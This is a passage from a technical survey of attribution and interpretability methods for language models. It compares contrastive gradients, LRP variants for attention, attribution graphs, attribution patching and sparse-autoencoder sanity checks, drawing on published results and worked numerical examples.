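| Logit of "barking" | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Logit of "crying" | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Logit of "walking" | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "walking" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions that Yin and Neubig computed from GPT-2 have this pattern. "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours it over "walking".

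Subtraction also removes credit for effects that change nothing. The softmax depends only on differences between logits. If a model added 10 to every logit whenever the prompt contained "the", no probability would change, yet "the" would get a large score for any single logit. Attributing the log-probability avoids this too, because its slope is already a contrast with the whole vocabulary:

∂ log pₜ/∂xᵢ = ∂Sₜ/∂xᵢ − Σᵥ pᵥ ∂Sᵥ/∂xᵢ

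But if the model gives the target a probability of 0.99, the sum on the right nearly equals the target's own slope, so the scores shrink towards zero. Comparing the target with a chosen foil avoids this problem.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which sentence is grammatical, so they checked how highly each method ranked it. They tested 12 grammatical patterns on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model. Contrastive scores were better overall at picking out the deciding word, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. The advantage of contrastive scores usually grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

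*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) reuses the test but points out two weaknesses. One of the three measures adds up the scores on the deciding words, which favours the gradient's norm because a norm is never negative. In two of the patterns, many sentences also contain a word like "many" or "most", which indicates the plural as clearly as the noun does, so a faithful attribution could highlight that word and score lower as a result.

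Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, collecting 4,000 guesses. The students' accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% without an explanation to 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. In the half of the examples where GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, accuracy stayed between 47% and 53% with every kind of explanation and with none, so the attributions didn't help people predict the model's mistakes.

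### Agreement with grammar

After "At the polling station people", a language model might predict "vote" because "people" is plural or because the scene is a polling station. To separate such reasons, Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, replaced the model's output layer with one trained to predict only whether the verb is singular or plural, or whether a pronoun is masculine or feminine. The attribution then concerns only that decision, although it describes a slightly altered model.

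The three kinds of language model tested were a 16-layer transformer, an LSTM and a QRNN, which mixes convolution with step-by-step reading. All were trained on Wikipedia text. A saliency method passes the plausibility test if the noun it scores highest matches the model's predicted verb in number, singular or plural. This rule applies even when the model predicts the wrong verb form.

Ding and Koehn measured faithfulness by consistency. They swapped nouns without changing the grammar, for example "nun" and "son" for "woman" and "boy", and correlated the two sets of scores. They also trained a smaller model to imitate the original and correlated the attributions of the two models. The results for the transformer include:

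| Test | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, newspaper sentences (verbs) | 0.551 | 0.842 | 0.734 |
| Plausibility, template sentences (verbs) | 0.723 | 0.895 | 0.849 |
| Plausibility, long documents (pronouns) | 0.674 | 0.956 | 0.829 |
| Plausibility, template sentences (pronouns) | 0.781 | 0.994 | 0.806 |
| Correlation after swapping nouns, template sentences (verbs) | 0.367 | 0.604 | 0.521 |
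| Correlation with the smaller model, newspaper sentences (verbs) | 0.160 | 0.584 | 0.239 |

The correlations are for cases where the model predicted the expected form. Random scores pass the plausibility test about half the time, so gradient times input did little better than chance on newspaper sentences. On the LSTM it did worse than chance on all four datasets, with pass rates from 0.288 to 0.452.

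SmoothGrad led on the transformer but not on the QRNN. On the QRNN, it passed 79% of the plausibility tests on the template sentences with pronouns, but its scores before and after the nouns were swapped had a correlation of only about 0.2. Cutting the QRNN from four layers to three raised IG's pass rate from 79.7% to 98.1% on the template sentences with verbs. Ding and Koehn conclude that users should test a method on the exact model they want to explain.

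The consistency tests are limited evidence of faithfulness, because a program that scored each word by its position would be perfectly consistent under both without using the model. Accurate attributions could also disagree, since a model with 4 layers may reach the same answers as one with 16 in a different way. The plausibility test can penalize accurate attributions, because a model can get the verb right for the wrong reason. In one sentence about "the fact that this happened two years ago", the model correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the top score to a singular noun that wasn't the subject. The model may have relied on that noun, in which case the attributions were accurate.

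### Rebuilding LRP for attention

LRP's proportional rule works for layers with fixed weights, but the attention layers of a transformer multiply activations by one another. From each token's activation, such a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each token gets, then adds up the values with those weights:

Attention weights: A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

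Output: O = AV

Here d is the length of a key. CP-LRP, a 2022 adaptation, treats the weights A as constants and passes all the relevance to the values V. The queries and keys receive none, so the method can't explain why the model assigned those attention weights. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

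Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that both variants are gradient times input with parts of the network treated as constants. For instance, to halve the relevance of a product, a programmer computes half of the product normally and declares the other half a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the output.

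Both variants also freeze the standard deviation in the normalization layers, which may explain much of their success. Just before such a layer, the scores from plain gradient times input sum to zero, as they did in the example of e₁/√(e₁² + e₂²) at (3, 4). With the denominator frozen at 5, the function becomes e₁/5 and the scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. However, e₂ then scores 0 even though it helps set the scale.

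AttnLRP's softmax rule does not keep the total relevance constant, as Arras and colleagues note. If zᵢ is the input to the softmax, aᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance that arrives at that weight, the rule passes back:

zᵢ × (Rᵢ − aᵢ Σₖ Rₖ)

With two inputs of 1, weights of ½ each and relevances of 3 and 1, the rule passes back 1 and −1, so the total relevance falls from 4 to 0. Arras and colleagues justify this loss by treating it like the share of relevance that a bias absorbs in an ordinary layer, since a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero.

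*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP also inherits LRP's dependence on how a programmer writes the function. One example is x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. The halving rule gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 when the product is computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as x₁(x₂x₃). IG with a zero baseline gives 8 for each input either way. A small attention network without a softmax allows the same regrouping, and AttnLRP's scores for the two versions of that network had a correlation of 0.79.

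### Does the new LRP find the right words?

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on 29,000 natural sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They attributed the difference between the two forms' logits, as in contrastive attribution, and used only sentences the model got right. The table gives the share of sentences in which one of the two highest-scored tokens was part of the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adds up what each layer contributes to the final logit and also treats attention weights as constants.

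| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

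The gradient's norm matches AttnLRP on BERT, which fits its success at finding planted shortcuts in BERT classifiers. On the Llama models it is barely better than random, so advice drawn from BERT doesn't transfer to these newer models. The ranking of the other methods also changes between GPT-2 and Llama, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why.

Two of the five researchers had helped develop AttnLRP. The group left out IG and SmoothGrad because those methods have settings that a user can't tune without knowing the right answer. The subject of the verb is also only presumed to be the reason for the model's choice. Some labels in the 2023 paper were wrong because it marked the first subject in a sentence as the right answer, even if that subject belonged to another verb. With correct labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small, based on the rank of the highest-ranked subject token, rose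 from about 0.60 to 0.81.

You et al., who did not work on AttnLRP, evaluated it less favorably. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, masked one token at a time, and correlated each method's scores with the resulting changes in the logit. On the short SST reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for IG. On IMDB, it was about 0.25 for both versions of LRP and zero for IG. They blame the softmax rule for much of AttnLRP's error, because skipping it in the middle and later layers improved the match.

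However, their reference is questionable. When they removed many tokens in order of importance, as in the deletion tests described earlier, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens better than masking one token at a time did (0.83 against 0.78 on SST, and 6.36 against 3.14 on IMDB). Masking one token at a time understates the importance of redundant words, so a low correlation with it partly reflects disagreement about those words.

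Later work has extended LRP more than it has tested it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic computer operations instead of whole layers, and covers 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. This makes LRP much easier to apply, but doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that read both images and text.

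### Explaining a whole answer

A language model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. If it computes a subtotal in one sentence and uses it in the next, the prompt affects the final answer partly through the subtotal. The usual approach discards this indirect influence because it computes attributions for each generated token, keeps only the scores for prompt tokens and adds them up.

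Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keep it. Their method, CAGE, starts from any attribution method and works as follows:

1. Score every earlier piece of text, whether prompt or answer, for its influence on each generated piece.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, and rescale the scores for each generated piece to add up to 1.
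3. Pass influence along every chain from the prompt to the sentence of interest, multiplying the scores along a chain and adding up the chains.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P₁ and P₂, and the model writes a step G₁ followed by an answer G₂. G₁ draws 0.9 of its influence from P₁ and 0.1 from P₂. G₂ draws 0.1 from P₁, 0.3 from P₂ and 0.6 from G₁. The direct scores make P₂ three times as important to the answer as P₁. With the chains through G₁, P₁ gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and P₂ gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the order reverses. For a matrix A of all the rescaled scores and the identity matrix I, the total influence is:

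Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted sentences from the prompt, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how fast the probability of the original answer fell. On a set of long questions and a task of listing facts, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on school mathematics problems, with an average improvement of 16%.

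Each of these comparisons is between a base method with the graph and the same method without it. The results are consistent enough to be convincing evidence that indirect influence matters, though some margins were tiny (0.184 against 0.185 in one case). They don't show that CAGE makes every base method good. IG with the graph did worse than all three perturbation methods with the graph, on every model and both measures. However, the test favours perturbation methods, because one of them hides sentences exactly as the test does.

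Walker and Ewetz also inserted irrelevant sentences into the mathematics problems and checked whether the scores covered all the real ones. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure, but the measure is too lenient. It counts a real sentence as covered if the sentence's share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the real sentences. With three real sentences and two irrelevant ones, that range is 0.17 to 0.5, so a method that gave all five sentences the same score of 0.2 would achieve full coverage.

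Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because, they say, negative values make the chains unstable, and they cite guided backpropagation and LRP as precedents. But discarding negative signals is what made guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP insensitive to a network's upper layers. In CAGE, each later sentence's attribution is an average of earlier ones, so attributions within a long answer could converge in a similar way. Comparing the graphs of a trained model and a randomized one would show how much this matters.

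### What a long answer costs

For a single prediction, gradients take less compute than erasure, because one backward pass scores every token while erasure needs a separate run for each. Long answers can reverse this. Hiding one prompt sentence and running the model once over the finished text gives the new probability of every generated token, so ten prompt sentences need ten runs, however long the answer is. A separate gradient map for each of 500 generated tokens needs 500 backward passes, and IG with 20 points needs 10,000. Attributing the total log-probability of the answer takes only one backward pass, but it loses the per-token detail that CAGE needs.

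Many users can't compute gradients because companies offer their strongest models only through a closed interface. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to judge which sentences belong together. It trains a second network to pick the prompt sentences behind a given part of the response. Once trained, the networks need no further access to the model. Rezaee and colleagues call the result observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence and a response sentence may share a topic without one having influenced the other.

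### Training a model to suit its attributions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by Guide Labs in August 2026, argues that better methods for ordinary models won't be enough. Its last author, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 randomization tests. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is nearly linear between the input with the word and the input without it, and nothing in ordinary training encourages this.

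The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effect of a specified intervention, and the model must have met that kind of intervention in training. To satisfy them, Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on masked text. Just before the output, the model's activations pass through a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of about 33,000, and each logit is an exact sum:

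Logit = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

Removing a concept's term at this point changes the logit by exactly that concept's score, which is a stronger guarantee than any gradient method offers for an ordinary network. However, this guarantee covers only the last step and doesn't explain how the earlier layers came to activate the concept. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender.

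Steerling-8B still relies on IG for input words, where the guarantee is weaker. The paper defines a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, but IG can give a different number, as it does in the saturated toy network. Training the mask makes the baseline meaningful, but it doesn't make the model linear between the baseline and the input. None of the paper's four interpretability measures compares IG's scores with the effect of masking.

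The approach doesn't seem to require much extra computation. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the approach can't explain the models people already use.

### Gradients inside the model

Researchers also use activation patching to find which internal components produce an answer. They run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The key" and "The keys". They then rerun the first prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the second, and measure the change in an output L, often the difference between two logits. This measures the effect of the replacement directly, but it takes one run per activation, and a language model has a great many activations.

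Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If an activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second:

Estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Computing this formula takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, and it fails for the same reasons. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens, and the first token's attention score is higher by 6. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998. If the patch changes the gap from 6 to −6, the weight falls to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the softmax curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of only −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03 and would miss a component that moves nearly all of the attention from one token to the other.

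Effects that nearly cancel cause another kind of error. If an activation raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through a later layer, its true effect is 0.2. Underestimating the second effect by 10% would raise the estimate to 0.68.

Two methods from 2024 address these faults. AtP* recomputes the softmax when it patches queries and keys, instead of relying on the slope, and adjusts the backward pass to reduce errors from cancellation. EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to the connections between components, averaging the slopes at points between the two prompts. In the attention example, averaging just four evenly spaced slopes gives an estimate of −0.96.

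Averaging also changes what the score measures. EAP-IG moves the embeddings of all the tokens together, so if two components do the same job, both can receive credit even though patching either one alone has no effect. This is useful for finding every part of a mechanism, but the score no longer predicts the effect of patching a single component. As with IG on words, the points between the prompts also don't correspond to real text.

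*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from LRP, because gradients become noisy in very large models. It still needs little compute, and it reports estimates closer to the results of real patching. Users of these shortcuts can check their most important findings directly, since real patching is possible for any single component, but there is rarely such a clear test for token attributions of a long answer.

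### Random models and random tools

Ding and Koehn, Arras and colleagues, and Walker and Ewetz ran their main comparisons on trained models, so those results don't show which scores would survive randomization. Researchers have applied that check more directly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a newer tool for looking inside language models. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time from a large dictionary. To judge the features, researchers often have a language model describe what activates each one, then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text.

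*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia, a family of open language models, with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. The comparison covered many model sizes and several ways of randomizing the weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random models scored similarly on how well a description fitted them, and the SAEs reconstructed both kinds of model's activations about equally well.

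The likely reason is that a random transformer's activations still depend on its input tokens, even though it has learned nothing. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe in a trained or random model, just as the input multiplier keeps the outline of a bird in an IG map. High scores can therefore come from the text rather than from what the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine comparison, along with measures of how abstract a feature is, since a feature for one word needs no learned computation.

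This result shows that the average score doesn't distinguish trained models from random ones. It doesn't show that the two have the same features, because two dictionaries can have equal average scores while one has features only for words and the other also has features for ideas that can be worded in many ways.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* summarises a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues: random SAEs matched fully trained ones at supplying features for simple classifiers and at changing a model's behaviour through edits. SAEs trained from different random starting points also produced different features. This is a more serious challenge than the one from Heap and colleagues, because editing tests whether a feature affects the model, not just whether a description fits the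 feature. A trained feature may still be the best available way to influence a particular behaviour, but showing this would require comparing its effect on that behaviour with the effect of a random feature.
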